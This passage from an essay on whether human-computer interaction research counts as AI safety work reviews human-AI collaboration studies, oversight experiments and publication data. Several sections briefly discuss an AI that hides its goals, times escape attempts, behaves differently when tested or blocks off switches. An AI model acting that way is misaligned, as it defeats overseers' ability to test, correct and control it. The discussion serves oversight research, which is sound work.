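| The better of the two, when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
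| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people, but that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. One of the studies they describe used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 73%. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

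Interaction researchers have put a lot of work into explanations and confidence scores, which made no significant difference overall. This is disappointing for the field, but it also undermines the adoption objection, which assumes that the research makes AI more useful.

Later work is more encouraging about what interaction research could achieve. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but not this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants had both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies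 assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result.

People can also combine their judgments with an AI's without talking to it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes.

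Useful collaboration is therefore possible, and the objection's premise may become truer as researchers learn how to produce it. But the meta-analysis also casts doubt on the assumption that companies would otherwise use less AI. A company that saw the hotel-review result would do best to remove the person and let the AI decide. If collaboration stays poor while models improve, companies may use just as much AI with fewer people checking it. Research that helps a person and an AI together outperform the AI alone gives companies a commercial reason to keep the person. For anyone worried about loss of control, that is a benefit, as long as the person can actually overrule the system.

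Feedback will be harder to give where it matters most. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable. A programmer can find out within seconds that a sorting function fails, but may never discover a well-hidden back door.

### Does ease of use speed adoption?

Researchers were studying what makes people adopt software long before chatbots. In 1989 Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, surveyed 152 users of four computer programs across two studies. In the first, people's self-reported use of a program had a correlation of 0.63 with how useful they thought it was and 0.45 with how easy they found it to use. Ease seemed to matter mainly because it made a program seem more useful. The general result has held up well enough that "technology acceptance" became a research area of its own.

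ChatGPT is the obvious recent example. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Developers could already pay for similar OpenAI models, which suggests that the chat window contributed a lot to adoption. But ChatGPT was also free, and OpenAI had trained the model on human preferences to make it better at conversation. The example therefore supports Critch's complaint about preference learning at least as well as a complaint about interfaces.

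Some people who want to reduce existential risk also rely on the premise that better collaboration speeds adoption. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends better user interfaces to get certain tools into use sooner.

The premise holds for features that users notice and like, but not for everything interaction researchers develop. When Li and colleagues added comments to AI-written code, programmers adopted more of it. When Buçinca and colleagues made people wait or decide for themselves first, people caught more of the AI's errors but liked and trusted the system slightly less, if anything. A study can therefore speed adoption or improve oversight without doing the other, and the objection holds only if most studies speed adoption alone.

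### Does faster adoption raise catastrophic risk?

Faster adoption could leave governments less time to act, as Critch fears, but it could also make them act sooner. Governments showed little interest in catastrophic risk from AI until 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and the UK held its summit within twelve months of the release. Treaties need politicians who care about the subject, and politicians care more about products their voters use. The net effect on the time available depends on whether regulation or capability responds faster to adoption, which nobody has measured.

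Critch and Krueger give a reason not to count on this. When a technology arrives too early, society usually learns by suffering the consequences and correcting them, but it could not learn from an error that caused extinction. Early adoption may therefore be useful practice with weak systems, but not with very powerful ones.

Customers' payments and investors' expectations of future revenue help pay for larger models, but most individual applications contribute little. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that a tool far from core AI research, such as one for automated negotiation, could speed AI progress only by adding to general excitement and investment. It would also slow progress by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small.

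They make an exception for tools that help with research, and programming tools are an important example. AI companies write a lot of software, so anything that helps programmers work faster with AI also helps those companies build the next model. The adoption objection therefore applies more strongly to the code-checking experiment than it would to a study of nurses and infusion pumps. If explanations let programmers approve sound code in half the time, an AI company could benefit more from the result than anyone who wants to slow the company down.

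### How much growth in use would cancel a safety gain?

Even if better design increases use, it may make each use safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses a rough equation from risk analysis, in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A design that helps people catch errors reduces their vulnerability, but its popularity increases exposure.

Suppose people use an AI tool a million times a year, and each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing some harm, so the tool causes 1,000 harms a year. A new design cuts the chance per use by 30%, to 0.7 in 1,000, but people like it enough to use the tool 50% more. The tool now causes 1,500,000 × 0.0007 = 1,050 harms a year, 5% more than before, even though each use is safer.

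In general, if a design cuts the chance of harm per use by a fraction r and raises use by a fraction g, it multiplies expected harm by (1 + g)(1 − r). Harm stays the same when this product equals 1, so the break-even growth is

g = 1/(1 − r) − 1 = r/(1 − r).

If a design cuts harm per use by 30%, total harm rises once use grows by more than 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. The break-even point is 11% growth for a 10% cut, a doubling of use for a 50% cut, and a tenfold increase for a 90% cut. Small safety gains are therefore the most worrying, especially when they come with a large gain in convenience.

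The formula gives very different results for the designs tested in real experiments. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, the forcing designs reduced by a quarter the share of people who followed the AI when it was wrong. Use would have to grow by a third to cancel that reduction, and there is no sign that people wanted to use those designs more. In two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, so r is negative and total harm rises unless people use the system less.

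The calculation treats every extra use as extra exposure, which is too pessimistic for ordinary harms. People who start using the tool were probably already doing the same task without it and making mistakes. If the 500,000 new uses replace unaided work that had a 0.5 in 1,000 chance of the same harm, there were 1,250 harms before the new design, 1,000 from the tool and 250 from unaided work. Afterwards there are 1,050, so the design has prevented 200. This correction would not apply to loss of control, because people who work without AI can't lose control of it.

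### Why catastrophes are different

The formula can in principle cover a catastrophe. Critch calculates that if an AI-related operation happens a million times, society needs to be 99.99994% sure that each one is safe to be just 55% sure that none ends in disaster. With 50% more operations and the same risk per operation, the 55% would fall to about 41%. If each operation were also 30% less risky, the figure would be about 53%, slightly worse than at the start, as the formula predicts.

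But these figures assume that every operation carries the same small, independent risk. That is reasonable for a chatbot giving wrong opening hours, but not for loss of control, where most of the risk may come from a few uses of the most capable systems, perhaps inside the companies that build them. A 50% increase in homework questions would add almost nothing to that risk, while a 30% improvement among the few dozen people who check an AI company's own agents could matter a great deal. An AI system that wanted to escape oversight would also choose when to try, so the risk would vary from one use to the next.

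A company can also count frequent harms, compare 1,000 with 1,050 after a few months, and change the design. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction per use from past cases, or correct a mistake after extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention a version of the risk equation that divides by people's ability to cope, which they point out may be zero once people lose control of a powerful AI.

Finally, the formula leaves out the adoption objection's main worries, that faster adoption leaves less time for regulation and brings in more money for stronger models. Both would add to the risk from growth in use, and no one knows by how much. A design could pass the break-even test and still lead to the next model being released a week earlier. The test is a good way to judge whether a hospital should adopt an interface, but it isn't enough to decide whether a researcher worried about extinction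 should publish one.

### Does one more study matter?

Companies employ large teams to make AI products easier to use, and they test changes on their own customers. If an academic doesn't publish a way to make a chatbot more convenient, a company will probably find one soon. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe this as a problem for people who want to speed up good applications, since the market may have produced them anyway. It is just as much a reason not to blame researchers for speeding up bad ones. Critch's ratings fit this, since in 2020 he scored the neglect of preference learning at 1 out of 10 and expected it to reach 0 by 2030.

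By the same argument, research has more effect where companies have little reason to do it. Customers rarely ask for a tool that slows them down and shows them their mistakes, so a researcher who studies such tools is less likely to duplicate a company's work than a researcher who studies how to make tools more pleasant.

AI use is also much harder to increase than it was in 2020. By late 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone. In an office where everyone already uses AI, a better interface can't raise the number of users by 43%.

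Better collaboration can change what people let the AI do. A company that trusts its reviewers might let AI agents work for a day without supervision, or change a hospital's software instead of an online shop's. Critics should worry about this kind of growth now, because it increases both the number of actions per person and the damage each action could do. It is also close to the first side effect on Critch and Krueger's list, in which a partial solution makes developers more willing to go ahead. Researchers could test for this effect by measuring how much participants choose to delegate, as well as how many errors they catch.

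### Designs that slow people down

Some interaction research may delay adoption. It studies measures that slow people down, such as waiting periods, required second opinions and prompts to decide before seeing the AI's answer. If a regulator required these measures for risky uses, companies might automate those uses more slowly, and people would catch more errors once they were automated. Anyone who objects to faster adoption would then have a reason to support the research.

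However, companies can decline to use such designs. Work on making models averse to gaining power has the same problem. Hendrycks and his co-author rate that work as highly important, but they expect it to reduce general capabilities somewhat and list as a criticism that it could make models less valuable commercially and in war. A safety measure that users dislike has little effect on adoption if it is published but never used. Lawmakers, insurers or cautious employers may have to bring it into use, and evidence of how many errors it prevents would help persuade them.

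The objection also applies to research that nearly everyone in the safety community accepts as safety work. Learning from human feedback began as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT popular. If speeding adoption disqualifies a study of how people check code, it should also disqualify learning from human feedback. Critch can accept this, since he marks down both preference learning and alignment. People who regard alignment as central to safety can't use his argument against interaction research alone unless they show that alignment work improves safety more for the same increase in adoption, which may be true but needs evidence. The comparison does not refute the objection, since both kinds of work could be speeding up a disaster.

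### Speeding up selected tools

Forethought argues for faster adoption of some kinds of AI. It describes three groups of tools that could reduce existential risk: tools that help people foresee problems and judge what is true, tools that help rivals reach and verify agreements, and tools aimed at a specific danger, such as systems that automate alignment research or detect new pathogens. The argument depends on the order in which capabilities arrive. If AI becomes able to design a dangerous virus in March and a monitoring system is ready in June, the world is exposed for three months. Bringing the monitoring system forward by four months would close the gap, even though the market would have produced the system by June.

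Good models are not enough, because institutions may be slow to use them. So Forethought suggests collecting specialised data, building interfaces, and preparing important institutions to adopt the tools quickly. It thinks around 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be making such applications a focus. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that speeding up useful tools is easier than slowing down dangerous ones, since anyone can start building without waiting for agreement, and few people will object.

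On this view, an HCI researcher who made a forecasting tool easier for government officials to use would be doing existential safety work by increasing its adoption. Forethought supports this view with arguments but no measurements, and it acknowledges that some of the tools could backfire. For example, better coordination could help a small group seize power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also accept that if a tool speeds up AI in general, that should count against it.

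It is hard to keep a better interface from also speeding up work on more powerful models, because people can copy it. Suppose a researcher designs a display that helps people review alignment research written by AI. An AI company could use the same display to review research on making models more powerful. The display would favour safety only if it helped more with the first task than with the second, or if it helped people catch errors much more than it helped them work faster. The researcher can test for both before deciding what to publish.

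## Whether alignment is already human-computer interaction research

A display that helps people review AI-written alignment research would belong to both HCI and alignment. Gilbert, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, extends this to alignment work in general, arguing in a two-page paper that alignment is a type of human-centered computing, the category that contains HCI. If he is right, many alignment researchers don't know that their work belongs to this older field.

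### Gilbert's argument

The argument has two premises:

1. The goal of alignment is to bring a complex technology into line with what people want it to do.
2. Bringing technologies into line with what people want is what human-centered computing is for.

Gilbert concludes that alignment is one kind of human-centered computing. As evidence, he points to the field's conferences, its funding programme at the US National Science Foundation, and its more than 40 years of work on questions that alignment researchers also face. These include whose wishes count, how designers can find out what those wishes are, whether they change, and whether the finished product is good for people. He wants alignment researchers to use this work instead of reinventing it, and suggests that the word "alignment" may be unnecessary.

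He applies the first premise only to what he calls the sensible kind of alignment, which universities and companies now work on. He excludes the circles where the term first became popular, and describes them with some hostility. But the two kinds are hard to separate. One of his examples of sensible alignment is learning users' preferences from their feedback, for which he cites a 2018 research plan that David Krueger contributed to. That plan also covers how people could supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to evaluate, a central worry in catastrophic-risk safety.

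The second premise is too broad, because two fields can share a goal and still need to answer different questions. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, should also do what people want, yet nobody regards a proof that a compiler is correct as HCI.

Gilbert restates his argument as an equation, partly as a joke about the norms of AI papers. L(AI, h) measures how badly an AI system does on something people want, h. Under the equation, any AI that minimizes the sum of L over everything people want belongs to human-centered computing. HCI researchers know a lot about h and how to measure L. But the equation assumes that someone can find such an AI, and much technical alignment research is about how to do so, because a model can score well in training and still have learned something other than what its developers intended.

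Even if Gilbert is right that all alignment research is human-centered computing, a given HCI study need not be alignment research, just as a study of birds need not be about penguins. His argument is a reason for alignment researchers to read HCI papers, but not for a safety funder to pay for the code-checking experiment.

### From two gulfs to three

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, compares the two fields in more detail. It starts from two "gulfs" that the design researcher Don Norman described decades ago. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make a system do what you want. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what state the system is in, and so whether it did what you wanted.

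In a drawing program, the user picks a tool and drags it across the page, whereas with generative AI, the user describes the picture and the AI decides how to make it. Terry and colleagues think this change calls for three kinds of alignment, each with its own gulf. Their example is a user who asks a coding assistant for a to-do app.

| Kind of alignment | What it settles | Example | Nearest of Norman's gulfs |
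|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the AI should produce | The assistant describes the app and its features | Execution |
| Process | How the AI should produce it | The assistant names the code libraries it will use | Execution, and partly evaluation |
| Evaluation | Whether the result is right, and whether the user understands it | The user runs the app in a sealed-off environment | Evaluation |

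One system they discuss, a spreadsheet tool, helps with all three. The user types a request and a model writes code, which the user never sees. The tool uses fixed rules to convert the code into steps in plain language. The user edits the steps, and the model writes new code from the edited version. People who tried it found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code.

This is more informative than Gilbert's argument because it shows which problems the two fields share. Alignment researchers also write about specifying goals, controlling a system while it runs, and evaluating its output. The code-checking experiment would be a study of evaluation alignment.

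However, Terry and colleagues consider a user trying to complete a task, and say that because of this scope they give little space to AI safety and deceptive AI. Alignment therefore matches human-computer interaction research most closely in the cases that worry catastrophic-risk researchers least. Terry and colleagues also concede that all three gulfs may be impossible to close for sufficiently advanced AI. Norman expected good design to close his gulfs, but an AI that can do more than anyone can list, by a process nobody can follow, would be a different kind of problem.

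### Alignment in both directions

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a team of HCI, language-processing and machine-learning researchers tried to survey the whole field of alignment (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024). They screened 34,213 publications from 2019 to January 2024 and analysed 411. They divide alignment into two directions. Aligning AI to humans covers finding out what people value and building it into AI systems. Aligning humans to AI covers how people learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to those systems. They think most earlier work treats alignment as a fixed, one-way task and neglects how people's values change as they use AI.

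Shen and colleagues also sorted the values in these papers using a standard psychological theory of human values. The theory did not cover what people want from AI as a tool, so they added a category for this, with usability as one of its two parts. By their definition, making an AI system easier to use is therefore a form of alignment. They found no papers in their collection on some other values, such as loyalty and protecting the environment.

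A definition this wide includes nearly all human-AI interaction research, but a funder can't use it to decide which of that research matters for safety. The second direction also needs a standard from outside the relationship between the person and the AI. Suppose someone wants honest criticism of their writing, a chatbot flatters them, and after a year they prefer flattery. The person and the AI now agree more, but only because the person changed. Shen and colleagues include criticism of AI in their definition, which helps, but anyone measuring success by agreement would miss the problem.

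The idea has attracted interest. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received more than 100 submissions, and that a session at CHI that year filled its room with over 100 people. The bibliography of *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) lists a version of the review among the 2025 position papers at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. The organisers started the workshop and the CHI session because they found HCI "notably absent" from alignment workshops at machine-learning conferences. For the 2026 CHI workshop, they invited a keynote speaker from OpenAI's Safety Systems team. The workshop's four themes were values, interfaces, evaluation and long-term change, and did not include deception or loss of control. The turnout shows that many researchers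 want to connect the fields, but it does not yet show that the people who train the most capable models use the results.

### Alignment as translation

A similar idea arose inside the safety community. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, a post on a forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines an interface as a way of translating between two structures. Norman described a refrigerator whose two dials looked like separate controls for its two compartments but weren't, so they translated badly between how the machine worked and what its owner wanted.

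*Alignment as Translation* applies this to AI. A system could predict the world extremely well by modelling molecules, without any concept of a cat or a tree. Someone would then have to translate a request about a cat into terms of molecules before the system could use it. The post treats this translation as the central problem of alignment and calls it "the prototypical interface problem".

In the comments on *Alignment as Translation*, a reviewer for a newsletter on alignment research objected that bad translation isn't the main danger, because an undo button or an off switch would solve most of that problem. The reviewer argued that these remedies fail when the AI is pursuing a goal, since it may stop people from using them. The post's author replied that an AI without goals can still be dangerous if it can make large, fast and irreversible changes, just as a nuclear missile silo with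 a confusing control panel would be dangerous.

The reply shows that interfaces can matter for catastrophic risk, but not that HCI researchers could solve the translation problem. HCI researchers usually study how people understand a system, whereas the molecular model is hard to translate because of how the AI represents the world. How it does so is a question for interpretability research, and observing users would not answer it.

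### Hullman on what HCI can offer

Hullman agrees with the HCI researchers who criticise alignment about the goal, but is less sure that they can change how machine-learning researchers pursue it. She remembers HCI researchers bristling when the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan called for a new human-centred engineering discipline, because they thought they already had one. Some well-funded HCI researchers set up centres for human-centred AI, while others complained that people were reinventing their work.

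Hullman compares HCI researchers to a statistician advising a team on a data analysis. The team wants a better technique, but the statistician may help most by telling them they collected the wrong data. She mentions designers who built a display for experts on disease outbreaks and expected to show the uncertainty in the figures. The bigger uncertainty turned out to be that some places collected worse data than others, which only the experts knew. HCI researchers are good at discovering such things before anyone builds the wrong product, and at noticing that different groups want different things.

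Hullman thinks machine-learning researchers can often handle narrower questions alone, such as how to lay out a choice between two answers. They have little incentive to join a slow collaboration, so she advises HCI researchers who want influence to learn machine learning and show what they can add.

One commenter replied that alignment researchers see the user interface as only one of many places where an advanced AI could fail. The commenter added that it wasn't clear how a better interface would help if a system had a hidden goal and was clever enough to manipulate people. Hullman answered that HCI covers far more than the final interface, but agreed that HCI wouldn't solve many of the problems that machine-learning researchers call alignment. Her position is more modest than Gilbert's and easier to defend.

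### People playing the part of AI

Some safety researchers have borrowed HCI's methods directly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), written by two researchers at OpenAI, called for experiments on the human side of alignment. It concentrated on a proposed training method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope the argument for the true answer will be the most convincing, because an honest debater can point out the other's mistakes.

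Language models in 2019 were too weak to debate properly, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters. They describe this as a variant of HCI's Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer so designers can test a system before building it. In their version, everyone knows the debaters are human.

The purpose also differs from HCI's. A Wizard of Oz study normally shows whether people could use the planned system. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the rules of debate reward truth, and testing that requires debaters who try as hard as they can to win with a false answer. If a false answer persuades the judge, the method has failed, even if the judge is satisfied. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct the biases of judges above some level of ability and amplify the biases of weaker ones, though they called this only an intuition.

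Finding that level would take ordinary experimental work with people. According to OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which announced the paper, such work matters even for simple questions because, for example, people's judgments of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally". OpenAI said it was hiring social scientists for these experiments. The fields Irving and Askell listed as useful ranged from experimental psychology to law but did not include HCI, although they had just borrowed one of its methods.

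### Combining human and AI judgments

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have been more explicit. Their plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), notes that the design of AI assistance for human raters "can be viewed as a human-computer interaction (HCI) problem". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues go further in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), calling it fundamentally an HCI problem. They work on amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems that may surpass them. Bridgers, a cognitive scientist, gave a talk called *Scalable Oversight* (2024) while on the company's safety team. In it she mentions her earlier research on how people exploit loopholes, such as a child who clears the floor by piling every toy on the bed.

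The study tested whether people and an AI could check facts better together than separately, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers sampled its verdict 50 times and used the agreement among the valid samples as its confidence.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Letting the majority vote decide those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences, and got about 30 more of them right than the AI did.

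Jain and colleagues then varied the help people received with these harder sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

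The result may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, and some raters had practised in earlier rounds. Practice mattered a lot. In a later round, people working alone reached 82.7% accuracy, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. A company using this method would have to keep retesting it as its raters and models improved.

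Apart from its label, the study by Jain and colleagues resembles the experiments by Bansal's and Buçinca's teams in almost every respect. It recruited people online, varied what participants saw and measured overreliance. The main difference is that a person's decision was the end product in Bansal's study, while here it could be used to train or monitor another AI system, so a mistake might affect everyone who uses that system. The raters also need not be in charge, and a designer can give them only the cases where they are likely to help. These differences are in how people use the results, and an HCI researcher could run the study without learning a new method.

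Some of these researchers have since left Google DeepMind to start a nonprofit. *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* reports an $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of catastrophic-risk work. Under the community criterion, this research on human-AI collaboration is AI safety. One commenter raised a version of the adoption objection, pointing out that better judges could also help developers make models more capable.

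*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the group's next study, was less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, biased answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12.7% of the items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have been right 78% of the time.

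Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human or AI raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. People who had help from the AI were also less useful as a check on it. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% of the time when they chose among answers Sonnet suggested. With suggestions, they did better on the questions Sonnet got right, which offset most of the loss in the overall average. The researchers did not assign the conditions in a way that proves cause and effect, but the pattern matches what Bansal and colleagues found years earlier with beer reviews.

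### Collecting people's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most widely used alignment method that depends on an interface. In it, people express what they value by choosing between two answers. Shen and colleagues list other ways to do this, including written principles, conversation, sketches, gestures, and indirect signs such as the options a person discards. An HCI researcher would naturally ask which of these lets people say what they mean with the least effort.

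An alignment researcher also needs to know what each kind of mistake does to the trained model. Hullman suggests borrowing from psychophysics, the study of how people judge stimuli, where researchers allow for lapses of attention. If an annotator chooses at random on a fraction λ of questions, the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring output A becomes

λ/2 + (1 − λ) × exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

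Suppose A's true score is 3 points higher than B's. Annotators would choose A 95% of the time if they never lapsed, and 91% of the time if they lapsed on 10% of questions. A developer who ignored these lapses would estimate the gap at about 2.3 points instead of 3, but would still rank A above B.

A bias that annotators share is worse than their individual errors because it can put the wrong answer ahead, and training then amplifies it. If people overrate one answer in 20 in an ordinary usability test, the problem is limited to those answers. But reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whatever earns a high score, so the overrated kind of answer can become much more common than it was among the answers the annotators saw.

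The largest difference in substance among these cases is in what researchers have to test. They can end an HCI study of a feedback interface once they have measured annotators' accuracy and effort. To find out whether the interface improves alignment, they have to train a model on the feedback and test it on people who never saw the interface.

### Systems that try to mislead

HCI researchers usually assume that a system's mistakes are accidents, so their results could make oversight of a deceptive AI look better than it is.

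Parts of HCI deal with deception. Security researchers test whether people can spot phishing emails, and several studies of AI advice asked people to detect fake hotel reviews. But in those studies the deception comes from a person, and the AI gives advice that is sometimes wrong but not meant to deceive.

Shi and colleagues' study comes closer, since one of its question sets asks people to detect lies by AI models. People had relatively many chances to correct the AI on these questions, yet their accuracy at detecting lies fell by 6.2 percentage points when they chose from Sonnet's suggestions. When the suggestion Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one, although they couldn't see the ranking.

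These lies came from a fixed collection, so the models that produced them could not learn which ones people missed. The objection still applies to a system that adapts to its overseers. HCI researchers could test this by training a model to produce faults that one group of reviewers misses, then giving its output to new reviewers. The experiment would need people who can train models, which supports Hullman's advice.

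The line between honest and deceptive systems is also less sharp than the objection suggests. Irving and Askell point out that an AI trained on human judgments may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people approve of. It could learn to mislead people without intending to. HCI studies of sycophancy and overreliance already cover systems like that.

### Results that people cannot judge

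Someone overseeing a highly capable AI may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, however clear the display, whereas a person using a word processor can see whether the page looks right. Terry and colleagues mention the referees who spent four years checking a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a statement about stacking spheres, and still couldn't certify it.

HCI researchers have worked with people who can't judge the raw output. The spreadsheet tool was for people who don't program, and the business users in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* had to find flaws in analyses they could not read. Jain and colleagues recruited raters with no special fact-checking skill. Researchers usually turn one hard judgment into easier ones, such as whether a quotation supports a claim.

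However, the researchers in all of these experiments can't tell whether the help worked unless they know the right answers. Jain and colleagues expect this to become harder as AI improves, because experts may no longer be able to supply an answer key. Researchers can partly solve this by giving non-experts questions that only experts can answer, and using the experts' answers as the key. This shows how well weaker judges can oversee a stronger system, but only up to the level of the best human experts. Beyond that level, alignment researchers have no answer key either, so the limit isn't a reason to prefer their methods to HCI's.

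People have special authority over what they want, and no expert could replace the people whose values are in question. But Jain and colleagues go too far in saying that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, since a single word can change people's moral judgments.

### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Many HCI methods depend on being able to fix mistakes after they happen. Designers release a product, watch people struggle with it and improve the next version. Terry and colleagues likewise point out that letting an AI act first and fixing the result afterwards is often efficient. But they say that when an action is costly, unsafe or impossible to undo, the user should be able to check the AI's interpretation of the request first.

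Human factors researchers have long worked under that exception. Makers of infusion pumps test them with nurses before selling them, because a design flaw discovered after sale could kill a patient. So the assumption describes consumer software better than it describes research on people and machines as a whole.

Testing before release is less likely to catch rare failures. The reviewer of *Alignment as Translation* thought that making AI slow and reversible would remove about 95% of the problems, and that people could then use the resulting system to build a safer one. Its author doubted that this would remove much of the danger, because the remaining failures could be deadly and too rare to appear in tests. If an AI system fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet the system would fail about 100 times a day if it were used a million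 times a day.

A larger test would find that failure, provided the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. An infusion pump does, because it can't detect that it is being tested. An AI system that can detect testing might pass any number of trials, with any number of participants, and fail later in use. HCI researchers would then need help from people who can look inside the model.

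## What publication data show about the separation

Tests that use human participants and also examine the model's internals depend on collaboration between research communities. Three studies of published papers measure how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. None treats HCI as a separate field, but they are still the best counts of who works with whom and of how often safety researchers study people.

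*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller) examines who writes papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines whether papers in one field discuss the other. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro) compares the fields' subjects and methods.

| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva and Oduro |
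|---|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | 12 conference venues | Two ethics conferences, a collection of safety papers, and the output of 35 safety labs and individual researchers | 10 conferences |
| Papers searched | 102,329 | n/a | 69,290 |
| Safety and ethics papers analysed | 6,442 | 3,555 | 6,408 |
| How they separated safety from ethics | Keywords | Where the paper came from | A language model applying written definitions |

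### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve venues. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES (a conference on AI, ethics and society) and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The researchers drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and kept the papers that matched at least one. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was something else.

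Roytburg and Miller scored each remaining paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. Papers that scored 1 were classed as "pure" safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They scored each author the same way, combining the terms from all of that author's papers.

They then linked authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the share of links within the same camp. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the camps counts once in the overall total but also once in each camp's total. For example, if there were 277 links within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between them, homophily would be 277/377 (73.5%) for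 safety, 214/314 (68.2%) for ethics and 491/591 (83.1%) overall. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about 51% of links would have been within the same camp.

### How half the authors can be mixed

The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 51.0% are mixed, 27.0% are pure safety and 22.0% are pure ethics. It seems odd that most links stay within one field when most authors work in both.

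Roytburg and Miller do not describe how they counted mixed authors' links, but the explanation must be there. The three homophily figures fit together only if almost every link is among members of two camps, as in the example above, with no third group. So they must have put each mixed author into one of the two camps, presumably the one that supplied more of the author's terms. Leaving mixed authors out would have made homophily 100%, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper. Any term in it would count towards both their scores and make at least one of them mixed.

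Someone whose papers contain 19 safety terms and one ethics term would then be a mixed author who counts as a safety researcher. This makes the two figures compatible, but the 83.1% is then better read as the share of collaborations between people who both lean towards safety or both lean towards ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

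A few words in an abstract can make an author mixed. The ethics list includes "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control", while the safety list includes "scalable oversight" and "human feedback". The code-checking experiment could therefore score as ethics, safety or both, depending on which of these phrases appear in its abstract. Authors with more papers have more chances to use a term from each list, which helps explain why 18.3% of all authors are mixed but 51.0% of those with two or more papers are.

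The method itself also produces some homophily, because co-authors share at least one paper and therefore some of the terms that decide their camps. Even if each paper's label were random, co-authors would end up in the same camp more often than strangers. To check their result, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors 1,000 times and found that the real network was significantly more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling authors' labels also removes the similarity that comes from shared papers. A stricter test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' camps.

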